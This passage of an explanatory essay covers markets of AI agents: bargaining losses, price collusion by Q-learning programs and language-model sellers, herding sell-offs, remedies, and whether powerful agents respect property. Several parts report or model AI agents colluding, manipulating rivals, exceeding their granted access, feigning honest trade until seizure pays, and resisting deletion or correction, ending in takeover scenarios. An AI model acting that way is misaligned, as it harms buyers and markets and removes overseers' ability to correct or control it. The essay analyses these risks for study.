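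Qi and colleagues also asked whether one versatile agent would take over. In the financial task, where each ordinary agent could use only one of four tools, they added a generalist that could use all four. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues explain that the specialists developed precise instructions for narrow jobs, while the generalist's instructions grew broad and vague. But all the agents ran on the same model, so the test does not show what would happen if the generalist were also more intelligent.

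In the scientific task, the economy came to rely on fewer kinds of agent. Descendants of a single agent, which carried out the reasoning, produced nine of the eleven successes during training. Their instructions grew from four points to eight and came to include checks that separate agents had previously made. Miller and Drexler had predicted that objects would sometimes combine into firms to save the cost of trading, and an agent that checks its own work saves that cost in a similar way.

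During the final tests, the system fixed every bid and turned off payments, rent and replacement, so the bids only decided which agent acted next. Exchange helped to build the team of agents, but the agents did not need to trade once the team was finished.

### Who pays for the reward?

All these economies need an outside source of money. Agents can pass money to each other, but rent, taxes and the first bid in each chain remove it from circulation. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) makes this need explicit in a framework for agents whose strategies nobody has specified in advance. Each agent has a store of energy. It uses some for every call to a model and some for every day that passes, and it earns more when a checker accepts its work. Agents can also give each other energy, but these gifts don't change the total, which can grow only through accepted work.

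Miller and Drexler recognised that whoever supplies the money also sets the problem. The modules that survive will be those that best meet the payer's criteria, even if those criteria don't match what the payer really wanted. If a customer pays for answers that sound convincing, the economy will favour searchers, analysts and writers that help produce them.

Conservation of money bankrupts groups that pay only each other, but it does not guarantee that every survivor is useful, either. Qi and colleagues show that colluding agents can survive, and even become a monopoly, if their group takes in at least as much money from outside as it pays out. Such a group might earn enough from easy tasks to cover its rent while outbidding newcomers that could solve harder ones.

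The modules do not need to share values. A searcher might aim to find as many documents as possible and a writer to use as few words as possible, and both can survive if their work helps earn the reward. But the system serves one objective, because the designer enforces the payments and removes modules that do not contribute. In Hayek's terms it is closer to a firm than to a catallaxy, since payments follow a single ranking of ends. Miller and Drexler imagined open systems in which many people own machines and pay for different things, but Baum's and Qi's experiments did not test that kind of market.

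The difference matters most when an agent fails. A module that goes bankrupt disappears, and its objective no longer affects the system. In a market where agents have separate principals, a company whose agent runs out of money still has the same goals.

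## What happens when agents can distort prices?

An agent that works for a company has a reason to push prices in the company's favour. The theorems about whether prices settle rule this out by assuming that every agent takes prices as given. But an agent can hold out for a better deal, misstate what a good is worth to it, or keep its price high while its rivals do the same, all without stealing or breaking a contract. Prices may then settle far from the competitive level, and some trades that would benefit both sides never happen.

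### Two traders with secret limits

Suppose a buyer and a seller are bargaining over a bicycle. It is worth between $0 and $100 to the buyer, and some possibly different amount in the same range to the seller. Every amount is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. Each writes down a price, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

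As in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, the halfway price gives the buyer a reason to bid less than the bicycle is worth to them and the seller a reason to ask for more than their cost. One equilibrium of this auction, meaning a pair of strategies that neither trader could improve on alone, is

bid = 2/3 × value + $8.33

ask = 2/3 × cost + $25.

A buyer who values the good at $60 bids $48.33. A seller with a cost of $40 asks $51.67, so the two miss a deal that would have gained them $20 in total. Under these formulas, the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25.

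To find the total loss, let d be value minus cost, in units of $100. For d between 0 and 1, the probability density is 1 − d. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain per meeting would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or $16.67. Because the traders trade only when d is at least 1/4, the integral starts at 1/4 instead, and the average gain is 9/64, or $14.06. They capture 27/32 of the possible gain, about 84 percent, even though they miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, because the missed trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

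Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no trading rule can avoid such losses. If the two limits are independent and secret, and the ranges they come from overlap, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- A trade happens whenever value exceeds cost, and only then.
- Each trader does best by reporting their limit honestly if the other does.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
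- Nobody outside has to pay a subsidy.

To make honesty safe, a rule has to stop traders from getting a better price by misreporting. For example, it could charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value. If the buyer's value is $60 and the seller's cost is $40, the buyer would pay $40, the seller would receive $60, and somebody else would have to supply the missing $20. In the bicycle example, no rule without a subsidy can capture more than 27/32 of the gain on average.

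The theorem does not apply to every market. If everyone knew that buyers always valued bicycles above $60 and sellers' costs were always below $40, a fixed price of $50 would work every time. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a trader. Garratt and Pycia (2015) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade can be possible without that assumption. Publishing traders' price limits would not reliably solve the problem, since Erdogan and colleagues' agents lost more sales when they knew each other's limits.

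A steady price does not solve the problem either. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) proved in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* that auctions like this one can have many equilibria. In one of them, both traders name $50 whenever they can accept it and otherwise name a price that prevents a sale. Every sale is then at $50, but the traders capture only 75 percent of the possible gain, less than when the price varies.

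### Do a thousand copies count as a thousand traders?

Competition reduces these losses. A false bid improves a trader's price only if it helps set the price, which becomes less likely as more traders join, while the risk of losing a good trade remains. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) showed that some trading rules become more efficient as the number of traders grows. In 1994, Aldo Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Steven Williams proved a stronger result for double auctions that collect everyone's bids and asks and trade at a single price. With m buyers and m sellers, traders misreport by at most a constant divided by m, and the share of the gains they lose is at most a constant divided by m². Doubling the number of traders therefore halves the first bound and cuts the second to a quarter.

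This is a good theoretical reason to expect self-interested agents in a large market to behave almost as if they took prices as given. But the argument assumes that the traders' limits are independent and that each trader chooses a strategy separately. Under those assumptions, a seller who asks too much loses the sale to a cheaper rival. If a thousand copies of one model all choose the same high ask, there may be no cheaper rival. Copies that estimate values from the same data will also make correlated mistakes.

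Statisticians use a formula for a similar problem. If the judgements of N agents have an average correlation of r, averaging them is only as useful as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand agents count as about two. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.68. The formula describes shared errors, not bargaining power, so it gives only a rough idea of how much competition copies provide. Copies can compete fiercely when their instructions oppose them, as they did in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions.

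Buying agents from different companies may not make their decisions independent. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how far their decisions agreed beyond what the gap between an asset's price and its true value would explain. More capable models agreed more, and whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

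### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating. Economists study this in simulated markets where sellers set prices in repeated rounds. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more in that round by being the only one to change its price. The monopoly price gives the sellers the largest joint profit.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two programs set prices by Q-learning. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given both sellers' last prices, and updated it after each round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one, and these random trials became rarer over time. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program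 to cut its price, the other cut too, and both prices gradually rose again. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, the same threat that keeps members of a human cartel from undercutting each other.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93, and the programs charged about 1.78 on average. After a forced cut, prices fell and recovered as before, but three further tests count against the idea of punishment:

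- The rival also cut its price after the researchers forced a price *increase*, which a cartel would have no reason to punish.
- A program that planned its price changes well could have raised its long-run profit by 17.5 percent on average, so the supposed threat would not deter a capable rival.
- When the researchers stopped the learning and paired programs with strangers, the price premium fell by 80 percent.

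High prices lasted because the programs stopped experimenting before they found out that undercutting could pay.

These prices were also stable in the ordinary economic sense, although buyers paid about 20 percent more than the competitive price. After a forced price cut, 98 percent of pairs returned to their earlier price or repeating cycle of prices, typically within about five rounds.

Q-learning may not matter much in practice. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms use it widely, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much lower premiums when programs could choose among 200 prices instead of 15. But pricing software seems to have raised prices in at least one real market. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose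 after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Language models reach high prices faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave agents running on GPT-4 a record of recent prices, a place to write notes and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how far above it they went. In their notes, the agents often expressed concern about price wars.

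Lee ran a similar market with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four providers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, 0 percent is the profit sellers would earn at the competitive price and 100 percent is the monopoly profit.

| Models running the four sellers | Extra profit captured | Average price | Markets that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
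| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices usually drifted above the monopoly price and customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed.

If all four sellers in this market charged the monopoly price, one could raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. Yet after the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. As with the Q-learning programs, something other than a reliable threat of punishment seems to have kept prices high.

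Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed there, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned at the competitive price. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. It was stable, but it was bad for both buyers and sellers. Lee used small models with little or no reasoning, and stronger models might have noticed that they would earn more at a lower price.

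### Selling at the same moment

Agents can also distort prices by reacting to news in the same way. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents. The price moved closer to the asset's true value because the agents agreed with each other and their information was right. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which said the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were language-model agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders.

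In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated agents that invest for many clients but run on a few shared models. The agents followed fixed rules, but Kohli based the correlations between their opinions on measurements of real language models. One provider had about 80 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. With market shares like these in the simulation, the opinions of any large group of agents varied about as much as those of two independent investors.

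Many of Kohli's agents also had safety rules, such as selling half a client's shares after a 15 percent loss. Such a rule may be sensible for one client but can cause a spiral of falling prices and further selling when many agents follow it. Suppose each fall in prices triggers enough selling to cause another fall half as large. An initial fall of 1 percent leads to falls of 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, and the total approaches 2 percent. If each fall caused another 0.8 times as large, the total would approach 5 percent. In Kohli's main simulation the spirals were weaker, because each additional sale moved the price less than the one before.

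Kohli found that in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed share prices down by at least 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. These falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so somebody watching only volatility would miss the danger.

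Kohli simulated trading in the shares of 20 large companies. In a replay of the 2020 stock market crash with agents managing 10 percent of the market, shares fell by a further 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold earlier but did not make the final low deeper. The simulation left out professional traders who might anticipate the agents' sales, which could either soften or worsen the falls.

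In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded an arbitrageur for steady returns, a herd-follower for following recent price movements, and a manipulator for trading often. They counted the hours in which each agent's strategy lost more than 2 percent. Herd-followers had the most frequent and shortest runs of such losses, while manipulators had the fewest and longest. Arbitrageurs had the most stable returns relative to risk.

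These results are weak evidence about markets because they come from one training run of each kind of agent, and the agents, including the manipulator, traded separately at past prices that they could not change. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) uses theory to examine how such agents would affect a market whose prices they could move. Herd-followers would make market-wide stress last longer, even though their own bad spells are short. Arbitrageurs would not reliably stabilise a market made up of agents like themselves unless something else, such as market makers (firms that regularly offer both to buy and to sell), pushed prices back.

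*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes contrary evidence from Federal Reserve experiments, in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a trading program that learned to manipulate a rival by directing a language model's posts on a simulated social network. This raised the program's profit by about 50 percent. None of the studies the paper reviews records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

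### Which remedies work?

A market can make lying unprofitable for a single trader by giving up its least valuable trade. The economist Preston McAfee proposed such a rule in 1992. In a simplified version for the bicycle market, the marginal buyer and seller, Ben and Yves, don't trade, but their limits set the prices for the others. Ada pays Ben's limit of $80, Xi receives Yves's limit of $60, and the organiser keeps the $20 difference. Neither Ada nor Xi can get a better price by lying. The total gain falls from $90 to $70, but in a large market one lost trade would matter little.

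This rule does not stop agents from colluding. If Ben lowers his bid from $80 to $71, Ada pays $9 less and Ben loses nothing, since he would not have traded anyway. Two people who have never met are unlikely to arrange this, but copies of one model that serve the same principal could do it easily.

Batch auctions deal with a different problem, the advantage traders gain by being a few microseconds faster than others. They remove it by collecting the orders that arrive within a short interval and trading them together at one price. The drawback is that no new price can form between auctions, as Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from frequent batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies. In Europe, regulators found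 that 99.9 percent of orders in periodic auctions took their prices from other markets.

Batching can still be worth the delay when goods are closely linked. In Goeree and Lindsay's version of Scarf's economy, a single auction that used everyone's demand schedules brought prices close to equilibrium. But batching does not remove the incentive to misreport or to keep prices high.

Mixing different models can make a market more or less competitive. In Lee's experiment, a market with one seller of each kind was nearly competitive on average, but mixing Claude and Gemini produced higher profits than using either model alone. Across all the mixtures, sellers did not earn significantly less than in single-model markets.

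Differences in the sellers' aims or information may matter more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient agents charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The premium fell to 10 percent when one of them pursued only immediate profit, but was still 21 percent when one ran on a smaller model. The premium was 36 percent with three patient sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But no single number of sellers is safe for every model, since Lee's four Claude sellers charged 43 percent more than the competitive price.

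Diversity among providers did not reduce the market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the size of the worst falls by only 0.2 percent, well within the margin of error. Different opinions mostly lead agents to move money from one share to another, whereas safety rules make them sell everything at once. Diversity did limit the fall in prices when a false signal affected only one provider. The signal lowered prices by 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of the agents, but by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent.

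Kohli found that three measures together reduced market-wide selling more effectively: giving agents different safety thresholds, spreading their trades over five days and capping their trading at busy times. This combination made the worst falls 63 percent smaller, at no measurable cost to clients. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also recommends hard limits on the agents' combined orders, and warns that adding more agents that use the same model does not spread the risk.

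Limiting what sellers know about each other may help keep prices competitive. Keppo and colleagues found that the premium fell from 22 to 7 percent when one of two sellers had less access to its rival's past prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using language models to set prices. Agents that saw a full history of prices, including their rivals', and chose a price every round could keep prices high even when their goods were identical. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and changed their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much hiding rivals' prices contributed.

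A rule against price distortion should let buyers compare prices freely but restrict what sellers' agents can tell each other. Hiding prices from everyone would defeat the purpose of a market, since manufacturers need to see the price of tin to know when to save it. Aldridge's survey supports restricting communication between sellers' agents, reporting that they colluded more in simulated double auctions when they could exchange messages.

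The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that in markets run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

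## What makes a powerful agent respect property?

Even when sellers collude, buyers still choose whether to pay. A strong enough agent could take the money without their consent. Models of exchange usually leave this option out, so they cannot explain why property rules remain stable, or why Cy did not steal a bicycle.

### What Mises and Hayek asked of property

Hayek took three rules from the philosopher David Hume: possession is stable, owners transfer things only by consent, and people keep their promises. When boundaries are known, traders can see which resources they can plan to use. Consent means that both sides of a trade expect to gain from it. If people keep their promises, one side can deliver before the other pays.

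Mises put more weight on actual control. As Beaulier and Prychitko (2006) recount in *Disagreement over the emergence of private property rights*, he distinguished having a good from being legally entitled to it. If someone steals Yves's bicycle, Yves is still its legal owner, but the thief is the one who can ride it. Mises thought that in economics "the natural having alone is relevant", and that legal title matters because it helps people acquire, keep and recover things.

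The two also disagreed about where property comes from. Mises held that private ownership of consumer goods has always existed, because two people cannot eat the same apple, and that private ownership of land came later. While good land was plentiful, people cut down forests and hunted game without considering the damage to others. When land became scarce, they recognised the waste and divided the land among owners, who would suffer the damage if they misused it. Hayek thought nobody foresaw such benefits. Some groups began respecting private property by accident, and they prospered, grew and attracted imitators.

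Hayek's account explains why a group gains when its members respect property, but not why a member who could profit from theft would refrain. The economist Viktor Vanberg made this objection, and Robert Frank similarly argued that even if altruistic groups outcompete others, their least altruistic members still do best. Beaulier and Prychitko defend Hayek's account as a conjecture about the distant past, before people could calculate in money. That conjecture may be correct, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from a new kind of agent that never went through selection between groups. Mises's account applies to such an agent only if disorder would harm the agent itself.

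### An efficient jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) replaces ownership with strength in the standard model of exchange. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without any loss to itself. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent wants anything that it could take from a weaker agent or pick up unclaimed.

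The equilibrium is the allocation that results when the strongest agent chooses whatever it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. Suppose A and B, the agents that traded compute for data, find 10 units of each good, and neither can use more than 10 units in total.

| Stronger agent | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 compute, 7 data | 7 compute, 3 data |
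| B | 4 compute, 6 data | 6 compute, 4 data |

Both outcomes are Pareto efficient. The stronger agent already has the best bundle it can use, so any change would make it worse off. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, a jungle has exactly one equilibrium, which is efficient. In that equilibrium, nobody takes anything from anyone. Someone who saw only the equilibrium might think that the agents respected each other's property.

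Rubinstein meant the model partly as a criticism of how economics students learn to admire markets. If efficiency were reason enough to favor a system, it would be reason enough to favor the jungle too. The outcome depends on initial ownership in a market and on strength in a jungle.

The weaker agent gets something only because the stronger one's wants are limited. If the stronger agent could use any amount of compute and data, it would take all of both. Piccione and Rubinstein defend a limit on wants for consumption, since people can eat only so much, but agree that it is implausible for wealth. It is also implausible for an AI agent that can always use more compute to further its objective.

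The model also leaves out production and alliances. The goods already exist, so nobody has to decide whether to produce something that a stronger agent will take. Weaker agents cannot join forces, although several of them together might be able to resist the strongest.

### When weapons cost something

Taking things usually uses up resources. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys models in which agents divide their resources between producing goods and seizing them from others.

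Suppose two agents have 10 units of effort each. Each unit spent on production adds one unit to a common pool, and the agents' weapons determine how they divide it. If neither arms, each gets 10. If one agent moves one unit of effort into weapons, the pool shrinks to 19. If this raises its share to 52 percent, it gets 9.88 and would have done better to stay unarmed. If its share rises to 55 percent, it gets 10.45, so an unarmed peace cannot last.

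Suppose force is more decisive, and each agent's share of the pool equals its share of the weapons. In equilibrium, each spends 5 units on weapons and receives 5 units of output, half of what it would have received in peace, and neither can gain by disarming alone.

Skaperdas (1992) showed that conflict is not inevitable even when agents have no property rights and meet only once. But in his model, one agent can dominate another while they cooperate. Other things being equal, the agent whose resources are worth less in production has more power, because it gives up less by fighting. So the most productive agent is not necessarily the most dangerous, though a very capable AI might be good at both producing and fighting.

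In 1995, Jack Hirshleifer studied how long independent, armed agents can coexist without a government. He found that the arrangement lasts only if fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone keeps enough to survive. Conflict over computers may not meet the first condition, because a single intrusion can sometimes give the intruder control of a whole system.

### Trade or seize?

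The choice between trading and taking can be written as a simple condition. The numbers here are only an illustration.

An agent gains g from trade in each period and values a gain in the next period at d times the same gain now. If trade continues forever, it is worth g + dg + d²g + …, which adds up to g/(1 − d). The agent could instead seize goods worth S once, at a cost of c, and trade would then end. It respects ownership if

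g/(1 − d) ≥ S − c.

With g = 1, d = 0.95, S = 50 and c = 10, trade is worth 20 and seizure is worth 40, so the agent seizes. It would keep trading if g rose to 2, c rose to 30 or d rose to 0.975. It might also keep trading if it doubted that seizure would succeed. With an even chance of success, the attempt would be worth 25 − 10 = 15, less than the 20 from trade.

The gain from trade shrinks as the agent learns to make the goods itself. Suppose it buys goods for 1 unit of money per period and saves g by not making them.

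| Cost of making the goods itself | g | Value of trade if g stays the same | Value of seizure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 60 | 40 | Trade |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 40 | Seize |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Seize |

An agent that expects to move down this table has no need to seize early. In the first row, waiting one period brings a gain of 3 from trade and reduces the value of seizure by only 2 (5 percent of 40). The agent therefore trades honestly until g falls below 2, then takes everything. A long record of honest trading does not show that an agent will stay honest once it no longer needs its partners.

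The other terms can change too. Seizure may become easier for an agent as it grows more capable, which lowers c, and S grows if trade makes the agent's partners rich.

### What comparative advantage does not promise

Even an agent that is better than people at everything can gain by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) illustrate this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the taxes herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning she gives up less by doing the job than the lawyer would.

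Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers even though it could do the work better, because maintaining them itself would take resources away from finding primes.

This principle guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that either will earn enough to live on. The lawyer would never pay more than $500, because she could do her taxes herself for that. Suppose an AI can do a repair with 50 cents' worth of computing and electricity. It will pay a person at most 50 cents for the same repair, so someone who does eight repairs a day earns no more than $4. If food and shelter cost $10 a day, that person cannot live on those earnings, despite gaining from the trade.

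Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and argue that much depends on which resource the AI lacks. An AI that can copy itself is unlikely to be short of time, but it might be short of computer chips or energy. If chips are scarce, the AI can save them by hiring people, who do not need chips to survive. If energy is scarce, the AI has a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end the energy shortage by developing nuclear fusion. But making and running more chips takes energy, land and minerals, so the AI could still come to compete with people for them.

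Human incomes can collapse even if nobody steals. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and the market cannot perfectly distinguish them from the rest. In every stable equilibrium, these machines take over and human consumption falls to zero.

Comparative advantage does not protect anyone from seizure either, because it compares only trading with not trading and leaves out the lawyer's third option of taking the accountant's house.

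### The case for giving AI systems property

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose a way to make trade more attractive than seizure. They consider AI systems that can carry out long-term plans, have objectives people do not want and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Today, a company would own such a system and could delete or retrain it at will. A system that expected this would have reason to resist, and people who expected resistance would have reason to act first.

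Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, listing humanity's first:

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

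Threats of punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be switched off would not help either if it were the AI's only right. People would give something up by respecting it and get nothing in return, so the AI could not trust them to keep doing so. A peace contract would also fail, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it.

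Courts can enforce small bargains, however, such as one in which an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. If an AI had no property rights, it could lose whatever it earned, and if it could not sue, people could threaten to destroy it to get better terms. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve or copy themselves freely, or a broad right to privacy. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* supports property and contract rights for a different reason, which is that they would lead to better economic outcomes.

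In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 from every round of trade. After 1,667 rounds, each has gained 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds required. But discounting also limits the total value of trade to 3/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor per round. That limit reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. If d is 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000, however long it lasts.

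This condition is easier to meet when rounds are short. If a round lasts a day, the AI has to value a gain next year at about 80 percent of the same gain now, which seems quite possible. With rounds of a year, it has to be almost perfectly patient.

The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter when it attacks. In reality, it could probably keep what it had already earned from trade. If so, only future gains from trade would restrain it, and the number of past rounds would not matter.

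Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by showing what people intend. If people grant AI systems rights while still able to control them, they give up something valuable, which makes their promise to cooperate more believable.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they come from societies where no group could come close to doing without everyone else's work.

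### Objections and replies

Property could make AI systems more powerful, since they could spend their earnings on weapons, political influence or their own improvement. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would make little difference for very weak systems, which people can control anyway, or for very strong ones, which could defeat people with or without rights. For systems in between, they expect a conflict if people withhold rights, so at worst, rights would delay it. They concede that a delayed conflict could be more dangerous if the AI had grown much stronger. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from increasing their own power without human oversight and punish violations severely.

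Their reply relies heavily on the claim that conflict is nearly certain without rights. If developers can retrain a system without resistance, or give it an objective that includes accepting correction, then withholding rights need not lead to war. Granting rights could give the system the means to resist.

Another problem is that people may have to accept a worse deal if the AI grows stronger. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning, it could expect 76 percent from fighting and people could expect 4 percent. Both sides could still do better through peace, but people might have to accept little more than 4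 percent.

People who saw this coming would be tempted to attack while the odds were even. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian's account of Sparta's fear of Athens, and argue that growing gains from trade can prevent it. The gains would have to be large, because total resources would have to grow tenfold before 4 percent of them was worth as much as 40 percent is today.

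The model also treats humanity as a single player. An AI that depended on ten thousand technicians could keep trading with them while taking everyone else's land. Trade protects only the people an agent needs, unless those people insist that the agent respect everyone else's property too.

In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people at everything, would not spare Earth even a little sunlight. Such an AI would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but Yudkowsky pointed out that this gives it no reason to do so. He compared asking the AI for that sunlight to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which is about the same fraction. Comparative advantage also does not show that people's work would be worth more to the AI than the resources they use. In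 the seizure condition, the agent will seize even when S is tiny if g and c are smaller.

Salib and Goldstein largely accept this about an AI that risks no serious loss in a conflict and gains nothing from trade. They reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point, and that people could delay it. For example, people could prepare to cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked, which would reduce what it could win. An AI with even slight concern for people might also leave them the sunlight because it would give up so little by doing so, but that protection would come from the AI's objective, not from trade.

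### Design, courts and dependence

Developers can design an agent to respect property, courts can punish it for theft, or its partners can make themselves useful to it. Each method changes a different part of the choice between trading and seizing. The middle column shows what it would take to restrain the agent that valued trade at 20 and seizure at 40.

| Method | What would restrain the agent | When it fails |
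|---|---|---|
| Design | It cannot seize the goods, or would not do so even for a gain of 40 | The barrier has a gap, or training produced a different objective |
| Courts | An expected penalty of at least 20 | The agent has too little to lose, or can defeat the enforcers |
| Mutual dependence | A gain from trade of at least 2 per period | The agent learns to make the goods itself |

Courts can match the penalty to the offence, and they can protect people whom the agent does not need. But if they catch only half of all thefts, the penalty has to be 40 to produce an expected penalty of 20, and an agent that owns only 30 cannot pay it. This supports Salib and Goldstein's claim that AI systems need property before fines can deter them. It also suggests that when an agent works for a company, it is simpler to make the company pay, as long as the company can control the agent.

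Mutual dependence can protect property without a judge and without anyone knowing more about the agent's objective than what it wants to buy. But the agent has a reason to end its dependence, since each good it learns to make for itself improves its bargaining position. Each one also brings the agent closer to seizing property.

Designers can try to make an agent respect property by using a technical barrier, like the encapsulation that stops one piece of software from altering another, or by giving the agent an objective that includes respecting ownership. Neither is reliable yet. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had exceeded the access they were given. Hadfield and Koh also warn that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising, and an agent that follows property rules in tests may not have adopted them as part of its objective.

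Software can make one kind of commitment that people cannot. Hadfield and Koh describe work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's code before they act. Such a program can be written to cooperate only if the other's code shows that it will cooperate too, which makes cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. This is harder with today's AI agents, because people do not understand neural networks well enough to predict an agent's behaviour from its billions of numerical settings.

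Courts and trade both restrain an agent less as it grows more powerful. A court can restrain an agent only while the court's enforcers are stronger than the agent, and trade can restrain it only while it needs what others sell. An agent that could defeat everyone and make everything for itself would respect property only if its objective led it to. Developers would have to get that objective right in advance, because the agent could refuse correction later.

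## Is a stable market of AI agents safe for people?

Suppose developers get that objective right, so that every agent respects property, no sellers collude and prices settle. People could still fare badly, because their influence on a market depends on what they own and can sell, and because trades can harm people who take no part in them.

### Wants weighted by wealth

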